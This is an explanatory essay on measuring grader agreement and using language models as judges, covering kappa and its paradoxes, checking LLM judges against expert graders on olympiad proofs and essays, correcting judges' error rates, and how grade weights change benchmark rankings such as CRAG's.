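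Weights make more sense when the grades have a clear order. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people graded the correctness of answers from a chatbot that explains university policy to students, using a scale of 0, 1 or 2. They often disagreed over whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2. The study therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles any number of graders and can give partial credit when grades are close. A measure without partial credit gave a lower agreement score.

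Weights can also make agreement look better than it is. Chen and Wan (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, had two people grade students' explanations of three physics problems. Each explanation could earn a point on each of three rubric items. The graders gave identical marks on all three items in 70% to 74% of cases, depending on the problem. Yet the weighted kappa for the total scores, with squared steps, ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, which counts as almost perfect under the convention. One reason is that two graders can both give an explanation two points but award them for different items.

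### When nearly all answers get one grade

As models improve, more of their answers earn the top grade, and kappa can fall even when graders agree just as often. The next table compares two invented sets of 200 answers, with the three lower grades merged to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Balanced set | Mostly high set |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders chose high | 91 | 180 |
| Only grader A chose high | 9 | 9 |
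| Only grader B chose high | 9 | 9 |
| Neither chose high | 91 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 91% | 91% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 89.6% |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Agreement on high | 91% | 95% |
| Agreement on lower grades | 91% | 18% |

Raw agreement is the same in both sets, but kappa falls from 0.82 to 0.13. In the mostly high set, two people who each chose high 94.5% of the time without reading the answers would agree on 89.6% of them. That leaves 10.4 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, and the two graders achieved 1.4 of those points.

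Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low figure is still a reason for concern. At least one grader found a fault that mattered in 20 answers, and both did in only two of them. But 20 answers are too few to conclude that the graders are bad at finding faults. The evaluator needs a sample with more faulty answers, which could come from harder questions or a weaker model.

Real data show the same pattern. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reports 94% agreement on "yes" but only 22% on "no" among examiners who gave yes-or-no verdicts on breeding. The paradox also affects comparisons between people and LLM judges. In *Autorubric* (2026), kappa was about 0 on a criterion with 93% of its marks positive. *BLUEX v2* (2026) is a milder case, in which two reviewers marked 200 yes-or-no rubric items for answers to Brazilian university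 entrance exams. They agreed on 94.5% of the items and had a kappa of 0.82, which implies about 69% agreement by chance alone.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* suggests a different measure, AC1, when a single result makes up more than about 60% of the cases, because AC1 is less sensitive to this imbalance. For the mostly high set, AC1 is about 0.90, even though the graders agreed on only 18% of the lower grades. AC1 is a reasonable measure of overall agreement, but it can hide disagreement about faulty answers, which matters to an evaluator looking for them. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing AC1 with kappa or describing it with kappa's labels.

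Kappa can also rise when two graders differ in strictness, even though such a difference is bad. This is one of two paradoxes that *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* discusses. Suppose two graders mark 100 answers as high or not high and agree on 60 of them. If both choose high 60 times, kappa is 0.17. If one chooses high 60 times and the other only 40 times, kappa is 0.23, because the difference in strictness lowers the agreement expected by chance.

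No single number avoids all these problems, so an evaluator should publish:

- the full table of counts, from which readers can calculate any measure they prefer
- raw agreement, and kappa with its confidence interval and type of weights
- agreement on each grade, with the number of answers behind it
- how often each grader used each grade

The last item shows whether one grader is stricter than the other. In the table of 200 answers, the two graders' totals are almost the same for every grade. They gave the same number of high grades, for example, but to partly different answers. The highest kappa possible with these totals is 0.98, so almost none of their disagreement comes from a difference in strictness.

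Either grader alone would report that 53% of the answers were high, so the overall share looks reliable even though many individual grades aren't. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found something similar when people scored students' written work on several criteria. The graders' total scores were stable, but their agreement on one criterion, the conclusion, was extremely low on one task. Stable totals are enough to report an overall figure, but not to choose which answers a developer should examine or explain what is wrong with them.

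### Which judgements people agree on

The IMProofBench study shows how much agreement depends on what graders have to decide. Normally the mathematician who wrote a question also grades the answers to it. To test how reliable this is, Schmitt and colleagues had several people independently grade answers to 18 questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades to compare. The graders marked eight yes-or-no points for each answer and could also choose "Not Sure". The table leaves out comparisons in which either grader chose "Not Sure" or "N/A".

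| Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The end result is correct | 93.7% |
| The model understood the problem | 81.5% |
| The answer makes useful progress | 75.9% |
| It contains invented facts | 74.4% |
| It contains a conceptual error | 74.0% |
| It contains a calculation error | 70.4% |
| It shows mathematical insight | 68.9% |
| It contains incorrect logic | 66.7% |

Graders nearly always agreed on whether the end result was correct, but they disagreed in one case out of three on whether the logic was incorrect. Some of this raw agreement is due to chance. For instance, if each grader had found incorrect logic in 40% of the answers, random marking at that rate would produce 52% agreement, and the observed 66.7% would mean a kappa of only about 0.3.

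This supports basing the four grades on the main claim. People can usually agree on whether an answer reached the right result, so they should be able to separate incorrect answers from the rest when the question asks for a result. Separating high from flawed will be less reliable, because graders have to find smaller errors and judge whether they matter. In proofs and explanations, the reasoning is the main claim, so even separating flawed from incorrect requires the kind of judgement that mathematicians often disagree on.

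The graders also gave each answer an overall score of 0, 1, 2 or 3 for progress towards a solution. They chose the same score in 56.2% of cases and were within one point in 89.6%, with a kappa of 0.40. An evaluator who uses four grades for research-level answers will probably see similar agreement.

Schmitt and colleagues found that some of the disagreement arose because the second grader didn't know that a result cited by the model existed and applied to the problem, and so marked a valid solution as wrong. They expect fewer such mistakes from the regular graders, who know their own questions better. That is plausible, and it means the study probably understates how reliable the published scores are.

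Chen and Wan also found that a grading assistant and an experienced instructor gave identical marks in only 62.3% of cases on a question about two boulders colliding in Saturn's rings. A second experienced instructor then graded the explanations and matched the first instructor's marks in 70.1% of cases. Experience seems to have helped, but agreement was still lower than on the other two questions. Chen and Wan suspect that the students' explanations were weaker or that the rubric was less well defined.

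### Merging classes after seeing the disagreements

When graders keep confusing two categories, it is tempting to merge them. An October 2026 study of impossible engineering problems did this openly, so its effect is easy to see. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 language models mechanics problems that contained a planted contradiction, such as a load that the beam in question could not carry. A program scored whether each model rejected the problem. For the cases in which models failed to do so, Yang and Wang also wanted to know why, and they sorted 232 replies into four classes:

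- noted: the reply states the contradiction but presents the problem as solved
- misjudged: it makes a check that should reveal the contradiction but draws the wrong conclusion
- adopted: it uses the impossible value as given
- silent: it never touches the impossible value

AI models did all of this sorting. Two models classified the replies independently, without being told which model had written them, and disagreed on 28. A third model adjudicated those 28. It was given the written definitions, the problem, the planted flaw, the full reply and both earlier classifications. Another model had already adjudicated the same cases, and the two adjudicators chose the same class in 26 of the 28.

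Many of the original disagreements were between "adopted" and "silent", so Yang and Wang merged these into one class, "unexamined". The table shows the effect.

| | Four classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two original models, 232 replies | 88% | 94% |
| Their kappa | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Cases on which the two adjudicators agreed, out of 28 | 26 | 28 |

The merger removed the last two disagreements between the adjudicators and about half of those between the original models. It also makes sense on its merits, because the model failed to examine the problem whether its reply used the impossible value or ignored it, and an engineer would draw the same lesson from either reply.

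As with any merger, though, the better figures don't show that the new scheme is more reliable. Yang and Wang say they chose it after seeing the disagreements. They call the classification exploratory and keep it out of the main score. No human expert checked the classifications.

An earlier attempt in the same study suggests that written definitions matter more than the number of classes. Before the definitions were final, an AI assistant classified 42 of the replies. Its kappa with the two models that graded later was only 0.39 and 0.37 on four classes, and 0.76 and 0.69 on three. Vague definitions probably explain much of the disagreement, but the assistant also knew which models wrote the replies, while the later graders did not.

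An evaluator who wants to merge two of the four grades should do so after the pilot and before the main grading begins, then measure agreement on fresh answers.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A low kappa shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. Choosing the wrong remedy can waste a lot of time. For example, rewriting the rubric won't help if the grader is tired, and more training won't settle a question on which experts disagree.

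| Cause | Typical signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A grader changes the grade when the same answer comes back, or sees at once what they missed | Shorter sessions, quoted evidence for each fault, more double grading |
| Missing knowledge | One grader rejects a claim that a specialist recognises as true | A grader who knows the field, or a fuller reference answer |
| Vague rubric | Both graders see the same fault but grade it differently, and this happens on many questions | A clearer rule with an example, followed by regrading every affected answer |
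| No settled answer | Informed graders keep their views after a discussion, and the disagreements cluster on a few questions | Accept both answers, or mark the question as unsettled and leave it out of the totals |

In the table of 200 answers, the graders disagreed on 63, and in 50 of these cases one of them had chosen flawed. The most common disagreement was between high and flawed, with 26 cases. The model rubric makes graders quote the fault, which helps explain such disagreements. If grader A quoted a false sentence and grader B never noticed it, B was careless or didn't know the subject. If B noticed the sentence and considered it harmless, the rubric needs a clearer rule about which faults matter.

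Regrading is the cheapest way to test for carelessness. If graders can't reproduce their own grades, there is no point in asking why they differ from each other. If they are consistent with themselves but not with each other, the cause lies elsewhere. One possibility is that one of them is stricter. Shin and colleagues estimated this with a statistical model that separates how good a reply is from how hard the criterion is to meet and how severe the grader is. In simplified form,

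log-odds that the grader accepts the reply = quality − difficulty − severity.

The two experts had severities of −0.036 and +0.036. For a reply with an even chance of acceptance, this difference changes the probability of acceptance by about two percentage points, so neither expert was noticeably stricter. Modeling grader severity is most useful when different graders handle different answers, because a language model whose answers happened to go to a strict grader would otherwise look worse than it is.

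Some disagreement remains even after good training. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts judged how well people handled conflicts and managed projects in conversation. Even after several rounds of calibration, kappa was between 0.45 and 0.64. The drug discovery study interprets its modest agreement on some dimensions as a sign that the judgements are partly ambiguous or subjective. This may well be right, but evaluators should rule out the other causes first, because it is easy to blame subjectivity when the real problem is a bad rubric.

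When graders disagree, it can be hard to tell whether the question has no settled answer or one grader is unusual. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam on a scale from 0 to 10. The average weighted kappa between pairs of examiners was 0.47. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for all three examiners without three contested answers to one question, and a similar 0.76 for two of the examiners on all 15 answers. The law on that question may be unsettled, or the third examiner may have misread it, and 15 answers aren't enough to tell which.

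When two examiners agree and a third disagrees, the evaluator has to ask them for their reasons. If the third examiner can cite a respectable legal authority, the question is unsettled and both answers deserve credit. If not, the third examiner needs the same training as the others. A majority vote would produce a definite grade in either case, but it could hide an open legal question as well as correct a mistake.

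## Using a language model as the grader

Grading by hand takes minutes per answer, so evaluators with thousands of answers often have a language model grade most of them. Given a reference answer, an LLM judge can separate right results from wrong ones almost as well as people can. It is much less reliable at telling a high answer from a flawed one or a flawed one from an incorrect one. Judges also differ in how strict they are, so people still have to grade a sample to find out how far to trust a particular judge.

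### What the judge reads and returns

A judge normally gets the question, the answer, a reference answer and the rubric in one prompt. ProofAutoGrader, which Luong and colleagues built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade olympiad mathematics, is a typical example. Its prompt contains the problem, a correct solution, a marking guide for that problem and the proof to grade. The instructions are to study the reference material, verify every step of the proof, assess how far the proof gets and only then choose a score. The model can give 7 points (correct), 6 (almost correct), 1 (partial progress) or 0 (incorrect). It writes out its reasoning and puts the score between two tags so that a program can find it.

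A judge's grade is usable only if the program can find it in the reply. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that rewrites its own code to get better at a task. One of its tasks was grading olympiad proofs, and the first version scored zero on it because its replies weren't in the required format. An evaluator who treated unreadable replies as a grade of incorrect would be marking down the graded model for the judge's formatting errors. In a separate test, Luong and colleagues took the last word of each reply as the grade. If that word wasn't one of the four grades, they used a second prompt to search the reply for one, with "not found" as a possible result. Evaluators should rerun the judge in such cases rather than assign a default grade.

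The wording of the instructions also matters. In another task from *Hyperagents*, a model predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. The system first told the model to be "rigorous and critical", which was unreliable. It got better results by having the model check each paper for a list of weaknesses and then apply fixed rules. A later prompt accepted 94% of the papers and was right about 52% of them, while an earlier, harsher one had rejected 75% and been right about 63%. The system attributed the change partly to phrases like "critical yet fair" in its notes. A word or two about attitude can apparently change a large share of the grades, so a judge's rubric should consist of steps and definitions.

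A prompt for the four grades could contain:

1. the question, the intended reader and any accepted readings of the question
2. the reference answer, with its main claim and the points that would change what the reader should do
3. the steps of the rubric, in order
4. a short worked example of each grade, including some borderline cases
5. an instruction to write down the answer's main claim, quote any fault that matters and end with one of the four grades

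The quoted fault lets a person check a grade of flawed in seconds.

### Checking the judge against people

To check a judge, people grade a random sample of the answers without seeing its grades, then settle their disagreements. The evaluator then tabulates the people's grades against the judge's. Cohen's kappa works here as it does for two human graders, but the most useful figures are how often the judge matches the people on each grade and how often the people agreed with each other. If two experts agree on only 60% of answers, the evaluator should not expect a judge to agree with either of them on 90%.

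Judges do very well on simple decisions. Luong and colleagues had a second judge, AnswerAutoGrader, compare the final results of 800 olympiad solutions with the reference answers and ignore the reasoning.

| People's verdict | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 517 | 8 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 274 |

The judge agreed with people on 791 of the 800 solutions, or 98.9%. This is good evidence for using a judge when the main claim is a short result and the reference answer is reliable.

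Grading whole proofs is harder, and the way evaluators report the results can hide this. Luong and colleagues compared ProofAutoGrader's average score for each of 14 models with the average from human experts. The correlation was 0.96 on 30 easier problems and 0.93 on 30 harder ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. These figures aren't comparable to the 98.9%, because each average covers 30 proofs and a score that is too high can cancel out one that is too low. Zhang and colleagues ran ProofAutoGrader's prompt with a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and checked each proof separately. The model chose the right one of the four grades only 56.1% of the time.

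So a judge can rank very different models correctly and still be unreliable on individual answers. It may also be less accurate at ranking similar models. Among 170 internal Google systems, which were probably more alike than the 14 public models, the correlation fell to 0.87.

### Why the middle grades are the weak point

IMO-GradingBench, which Luong and colleagues released in November 2025, tests judges by having them grade one proof at a time. It contains 1,000 proofs that models wrote for 30 olympiad problems, each with an expert's score from 0 to 7. A score of 7 counts as "correct", 4 to 6 as "almost", 1 to 3 as "partial" and 0 as "incorrect". The four grades are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The judges see the problem and the proof but no reference solution or marking guide.

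| Judge | Right grade | Average error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 50.2% | 18.4% |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 30.2% |

Luong and colleagues calculated the average error by converting the judges' grades back into scores of 7, 6, 1 and 0 and comparing them with the experts' original scores. Even a perfect judge would have an average error of 3.9%, because the conversion changes some scores, such as an expert's 4, which becomes a 6. Confusing "almost" with "partial" can add as many as five points to the error, compared with one point for confusing "correct" with "almost". The IMO Gold model chose the right grade less often than o3 but had a smaller average error because its mistakes were smaller on average.

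These results are old, and the judges had no reference solution. The accuracy of o4-mini was 47.3% here and 56.1% in *Hyperagents*, where the prompt included a reference solution and marking guide. This suggests that these additions help, although the two prompts also differ in other ways. Even with them, o4-mini chose the wrong grade for more than two in five proofs.

Two of ProofAutoGrader's mistakes show what makes these decisions hard. One proof concluded that B ≥ C because A ≥ B and A ≥ C, which doesn't follow (take A = 5, B = 3 and C = 4). ProofAutoGrader accepted this step, but the experts gave the proof 0 points. The other proof used an approach that the marking guide didn't cover, and its key lemma left out a necessary condition. An expert saw that adding the condition would immediately fix the proof and gave it 6 points. ProofAutoGrader gave it 0 because the lemma was false as written.

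The second mistake, in which the judge found a real fault but misjudged its severity, matters more for the four grades because severity separates flawed from incorrect. On 840 proofs, ProofAutoGrader most often confused "partial" with "incorrect". Luong and colleagues recommend that people check its individual grades.

### What a better prompt gained and lost

Zhang and colleagues let their system rewrite ProofAutoGrader over 200 rounds. The best version chose the right grade for 60.1% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench, up from 56.1%. Many of its new rules concern the boundary between "correct" and "almost". A proof now gets 7 points only if it has no gaps. It gets at most 6 if it contains a small arithmetic slip, if it uses "clearly" to skip a step the reader would have to check, or if the judge has any doubt. The new rules are more generous at the bottom of the scale, where a proof can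 earn 1 point by substantially reaching a milestone in the marking guide, even if small gaps remain.

The average error hardly changed, falling from 17.8% to 17.5% of the scale, although the new judge graded about 40 more proofs out of every 1,000 (4%) correctly. If each of those grades had moved by just one point and nothing else had changed, the average error would have fallen by about 0.6 percentage points, twice as much as it did. Some other grades must therefore have moved further from the experts' scores.

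Two of the new rules would also be risky when comparing model versions. Under one, the judge gives 6 points when in doubt, although flawed shouldn't be a compromise grade. Under the other, 7 points should be rare, with a target of about 30% to 40% of solutions. If a new model version wrote far more faultless answers, a judge with this target might mark some of them down. A rubric should define what earns each grade without specifying how common the grade should be.

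### Proofs with planted errors

When a judge disagrees with an expert, it isn't always clear which is right. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) reduced this problem in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* by planting the errors themselves. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US mathematical olympiad and wrote 48 candidate solutions, nearly all with deliberate faults that should lose a known number of points under the marking scheme. The most common faults were logical gaps, followed by misapplied theorems.

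Two experts graded the solutions from 0 to 7. Their scores matched in 58% of cases and were within one point in 85%. Their quadratically weighted kappa was 0.76. So two experts often differ by a point, even when the errors are designed to fit the marking scheme.

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models as judges, most of them both with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. The table shows weighted kappa with the human scores for some of these models, and how many points too high or too low the models' scores were on average. Each score is the average of 16 attempts.

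| Judge | Kappa with reference | Kappa without | Points too high or low, with reference | Points too high or low, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.23 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.98 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | 0.39 | +1.33 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.50 | −0.08 |
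| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.28 | +2.92 | +1.04 |

The best result with the reference material was 0.69, compared with 0.76 between the experts. With only 48 solutions, that gap could be due to chance. The gap in exact agreement is wider. On single attempts with the reference material, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched the human score about 41% of the time, while the two experts matched each other 58% of the time. Newer models may well do better. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones models make on their own.

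Letting the grader reason before answering made a large difference, so turning reasoning off to save money is a poor choice. On single attempts with the reference material, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a kappa of 0.63 with its reasoning mode on and 0.23 with it off.

Most of the larger models graded better with the reference solution and marking scheme, but GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B graded worse. Ospanov and colleagues found that small models often failed to follow the reference solution. They also suggest that a list of items worth points leads small models to award most of those points. An evaluator using a small model as a judge should therefore test it with and without the reference solution and marking scheme.

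Ospanov and colleagues also had the model write a justification for each possible score from 0 to 7. The same model then rated how fair the justifications were, and an algorithm directed more of the ratings to the scores that looked most promising. Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts, this raised the kappa of Gemini 3 Pro Preview from about 0.45 to 0.63. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already graded well, gained little or nothing. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme. With four grades, a simpler version would have the judge argue for high and then for flawed before choosing between them.

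### Strict judges, lenient judges and upgrades

The last two columns of the table show that some judges give too many points and others too few. This lowers a judge's kappa but not its correlation with human scores. If a judge took 200 points off every essay, the correlation would stay the same.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), an audit with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance, measured how large such differences are. Twelve models scored school essays in Portuguese and English, with several attempts per essay. On 977 Portuguese essays scored from 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. Yet the judges' correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who looked only at correlation would have thought them nearly interchangeable. On the English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was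 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set of essays, compared with about 1% between two trained people.

The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites where students submit practice essays, and little is known about the graders. It is therefore unclear which judges are too strict and which are too lenient, but this doesn't affect the 219-point difference between the judges.

Replacing a judge with a newer model from the same provider can cause a similar shift. Sunkavalli compared five such pairs, and in all five the newer model was clearly stricter or more lenient than the older one. The largest shift was 133 points, or 13% of the scale. A school that upgraded its judge between two terms could mistake such a shift for a change in its students' writing. An evaluator comparing two versions of a model could make the same mistake, so the judge must stay the same throughout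 the comparison. That isn't always possible when someone else hosts the judge. One of the 12 judges became unavailable partway through the audit because its provider had classed it as a legacy model.

Regrading a fixed set of answers at regular intervals, as with human graders, can catch most of these shifts. In the audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest took about 100. Small samples work because both judges score the same essays, so differences in quality between essays don't affect the comparison.

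Running the same judge several times doesn't solve the problem. Sunkavalli found that one or two attempts per essay already gave fairly reproducible scores. Further attempts made the scores steadier, but on the Portuguese essays and three of the four English sets, the judges were still less accurate than a second trained person. Averaging removes only the part of the error that changes between attempts. A judge that treats the far side of the Moon as always dark will grade the flawed Moon answer as high every time.

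The olympiad study found larger gains for some judges. Averaging 16 attempts raised the kappa of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.59 to 0.68, presumably because its scores varied a lot. The kappa of GPT-4o, which gave about three points too many, stayed at 0.06. An evaluator can grade a sample a few times to see whether a judge's scores vary enough for averaging to help.

Calibrating against human scores works better. In the audit, 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. Calibration turned the false 133-point decline into a change of 0.1 points, but it didn't make the judges agree with people about which individual essays were better.

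Sunkavalli also found that scores for different qualities of an essay influence each other about half as much when the judge gives each one in a separate call. Evaluators who record truth and relevance separately should probably use a separate call for each.

### Correcting the share of incorrect answers

An evaluator can correct the share of answers that get each of the four grades, but can't calibrate the grades themselves by adding or subtracting points. Suppose people have graded a sample and found that the judge correctly identifies 70% of the incorrect answers and wrongly marks 5% of the others as incorrect. The judge then grades all of a model's answers and marks 12% of them as incorrect.

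That 12% leaves out the incorrect answers that the judge missed and includes some that weren't incorrect. If *p* is the true share of incorrect answers, then

observed share = 0.70*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) ≈ 0.108.

The true share is therefore about 10.8%. If the judge labels 10% of a newer version's answers incorrect, the same formula gives about 7.7%. The table works this through for 1,000 answers from each version.

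| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers | 108 | 77 |
| Incorrect answers that the judge catches | 75 | 54 |
| Other answers | 892 | 923 |
| Other answers that the judge wrongly flags | 45 | 46 |
| Total that the judge calls incorrect | 120 | 100 |

The judge's grades show an improvement of 2 percentage points, but the corrected improvement is about 3.1. The grades understate the improvement because false alarms stay almost constant while the number of real errors falls. False alarms also waste a developer's time, since 46 of the 100 answers flagged in the new version aren't incorrect.

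The correction stretches random variation along with the difference. If 2 points could easily be chance, so could the corrected 3.1.

It also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, and a small difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the new version still gets 10.8% of its answers wrong but writes more clearly, so the judge's false alarm rate falls from 5% to 2.8%. The judge would again mark about 10% of the new version's answers incorrect, and the formula would show an improvement that never happened. The same would happen if the new version's mistakes were more convincing and the judge caught only about 51% of them. The safest approach is to have people grade a sample from each version and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each.

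Those samples can't be too small, especially for the false alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 200 answers that people rated as not incorrect, its estimated false alarm rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. If the judge flags 12% of all answers as incorrect, a false alarm rate of 3% implies that about 13% really are incorrect, while a rate of 9% implies only 5%. When few answers are incorrect, most of them can be wrongly flagged, so a small change in the false alarm rate has a large effect on the estimate.

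The method extends to all four grades. The evaluator measures how often the judge gives each grade to answers that people graded high, flawed, irrelevant or incorrect, then solves four equations instead of one. But it works badly when the judge can hardly tell two grades apart. Suppose a judge gives high to 95% of the high answers and also to 80% of the flawed ones. Among answers that are either high or flawed, a change of one percentage point in the judge's share of high grades would correspond to a change of about 6.7 points in the true share, because 1 / (0.95 − 0.80) ≈ 6.7. Ordinary sampling error would therefore make the estimate too imprecise to use. In that case, people should grade a random sample of those answers and use it to estimate the split between high and flawed.

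## Turning the grades into a score

After grading, the evaluator knows what share of a model's answers earned each grade. Ranking models by four separate shares is awkward, so most evaluations reduce them to one score. The evaluator assigns each grade a number of points, called its weight, and averages the points over all the model's answers. Different weights can rank the same models differently, so evaluators need a reason for the weights they choose.

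### The formula and its two free choices

The score is the sum of each grade's share times its weight:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + *w*₄*p*₄

Here *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of high, flawed, irrelevant and incorrect answers, which add up to 1, and *w*₁ to *w*₄ are the weights. In the earlier example of 200 double-graded answers, grader A gave 53% high, 25% flawed, 10% irrelevant and 12% incorrect. With weights of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, the score is 0.53 + 0.125 + 0 − 0.12 = 0.535, or 53.5 points out of 100. Grader B's grades give 51.5 points, even though the two graders disagreed on 63 answers.

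Four weights look like four decisions, but only two of them affect a ranking. Adding the same number *a* to every weight adds *a* to every model's score, because the shares add up to 1. Multiplying every weight by a positive number *b* multiplies every score by *b*. In symbols,

Σ(*a* + *b**w*ₖ)*p*ₖ = *a* + *b* Σ*w*ₖ*p*ₖ.

Adding the same number to every weight, or multiplying every weight by the same positive number, doesn't change how the models rank. An evaluator can therefore set high to 1 and incorrect to 0, and only has to choose weights for flawed and irrelevant. For example, adding 1 to the weights 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 and then halving them gives 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. An irrelevant answer now visibly earns half marks, which may surprise someone who thought the original weights gave it nothing.

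### CRAG and a tie between two systems

The CRAG benchmark, which Yang and colleagues at Meta and two universities published in 2024, uses the weights 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 for four similar grades:

- perfect (1): right, with nothing invented
- acceptable (0.5): useful, with minor errors that don't make it less useful
- missing (0): an "I don't know", an empty reply or a request for clarification
- incorrect (−1): wrong or irrelevant

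Yang and colleagues used the grade "acceptable", which is milder than "flawed", and the grade "missing", which covers abstentions rather than digressions. They penalized incorrect answers more heavily than missing ones because invented answers can destroy users' trust. They had people grade the answers of five commercial systems. The results are too old to describe today's products, but they show how weights affect scores.

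| System | Perfect | Acceptable | Missing | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 62.6% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 17.9% | 50.6 |
| Gemini Advanced | 60.8% | 10.1% | 12.5% | 16.6% | 49.3 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8% | 13.3% | 1.9% | 25.0% | 41.5 |
| Meta SG | 52.5% | 9.7% | 21.8% | 16.0% | 41.4 |
| Perplexity.ai | 55.8% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 25.3% | 34.9 |

ChatGPT Plus and Meta SG have nearly the same score, but ChatGPT Plus almost always answered and was wrong a quarter of the time, while Meta SG left more than a fifth of the questions unanswered. The next table shows their scores with different penalties for an incorrect answer.

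| Penalty | ChatGPT Plus | Meta SG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5 | 57.4 |
| 1 (CRAG) | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 25.4 |
| 3 | −8.6 | 9.4 |

With no penalty, ChatGPT Plus leads by 9.1 points. Its share of incorrect answers is 9.0 points higher, so each point of penalty reduces its lead by 9.0 points. It loses the lead when the penalty exceeds 9.1 / 9.0, or about 1.01, which is just above CRAG's penalty of 1.

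Changing the weight of "acceptable" can also break the tie. At a weight of 1, ChatGPT Plus leads by 1.9 points, and at 0, Meta SG leads by 1.7. CRAG's automatic version effectively uses a weight of 1, because its LLM judges don't separate perfect answers from acceptable ones.

The scores so far count every question equally. Yang and colleagues also weighted the questions by how often people ask each type, which clearly separates the two systems. Meta SG's score rises to 50.5, while ChatGPT Plus's barely changes, at 41.8. With this weighting, Meta SG would lead at any penalty above about 0.25. The mix of questions can matter as much as the weights of the grades, so an evaluator who wants to predict users' experience should match the mix of questions that users ask.

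The choice of weights can also determine whether a developer keeps a new feature. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo search results and a database to consult, its share of accurate answers rose from 33.5% to 43.6%, but its share of incorrect ones rose from 13.5% to 30.1%. With a penalty of 1 point per incorrect answer, its score fell from 20.0 to 13.4. With a penalty below about 0.6, its score would have risen.

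### Comparisons that need no weights

Some pairs of systems rank in the same order under any weights that never give a better grade fewer points than a worse one. To find these pairs, the evaluator adds up each system's share of answers in each grade, starting with the best grade, and compares the running totals after each grade.

| System | Perfect | At least acceptable | At least missing |
|---|---|---|---|
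| Copilot Pro | 62.6% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| Gemini Advanced | 60.8% | 70.9% | 83.4% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8% | 73.1% | 75.0% |
| Meta SG | 52.5% | 62.2% | 84.0% |
| Perplexity.ai | 55.8% | 64.6% | 74.7% |

Copilot Pro is ahead of ChatGPT Plus in all three columns. This is dominance, and it means that Copilot Pro scores at least as well under any weights that respect the order. The reason is that a score is the weight of the lowest grade plus, for each cut-off, the points gained by crossing it times the share of answers that do so. With CRAG's weights, crossing from incorrect to missing gains 1 point, and each of the two higher steps gains 0.5. Copilot Pro's lead is therefore

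1 × 7.1 + 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 9.1 points.

Other weights would change the multipliers, but none of them could be negative, so the sum can't be either.

ChatGPT Plus is ahead of Meta SG at the first two cut-offs and behind at the last, so their order depends on the weights chosen. Only four of the ten pairs keep the same order whatever the weights: Copilot Pro beats ChatGPT Plus, and Copilot Pro, Gemini Advanced and ChatGPT Plus each beat Perplexity.ai. Gemini Advanced overtakes Copilot Pro, the apparent winner, if the penalty is above 2. Some of the gaps are also small enough to be due to chance, such as ChatGPT Plus's 0.3-point lead over Perplexity.ai at the last cut-off.

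Dominance also depends on the order of the grades. Someone who would rather have a wrong answer than none would put "missing" at the bottom. The last column would then be 92.2% for Copilot Pro and 98.1% for ChatGPT Plus, so Copilot Pro would no longer dominate. Since "irrelevant" and "incorrect" have no agreed order, an evaluator using the four grades should check for dominance under both orders and claim it without qualification only if it holds under both.

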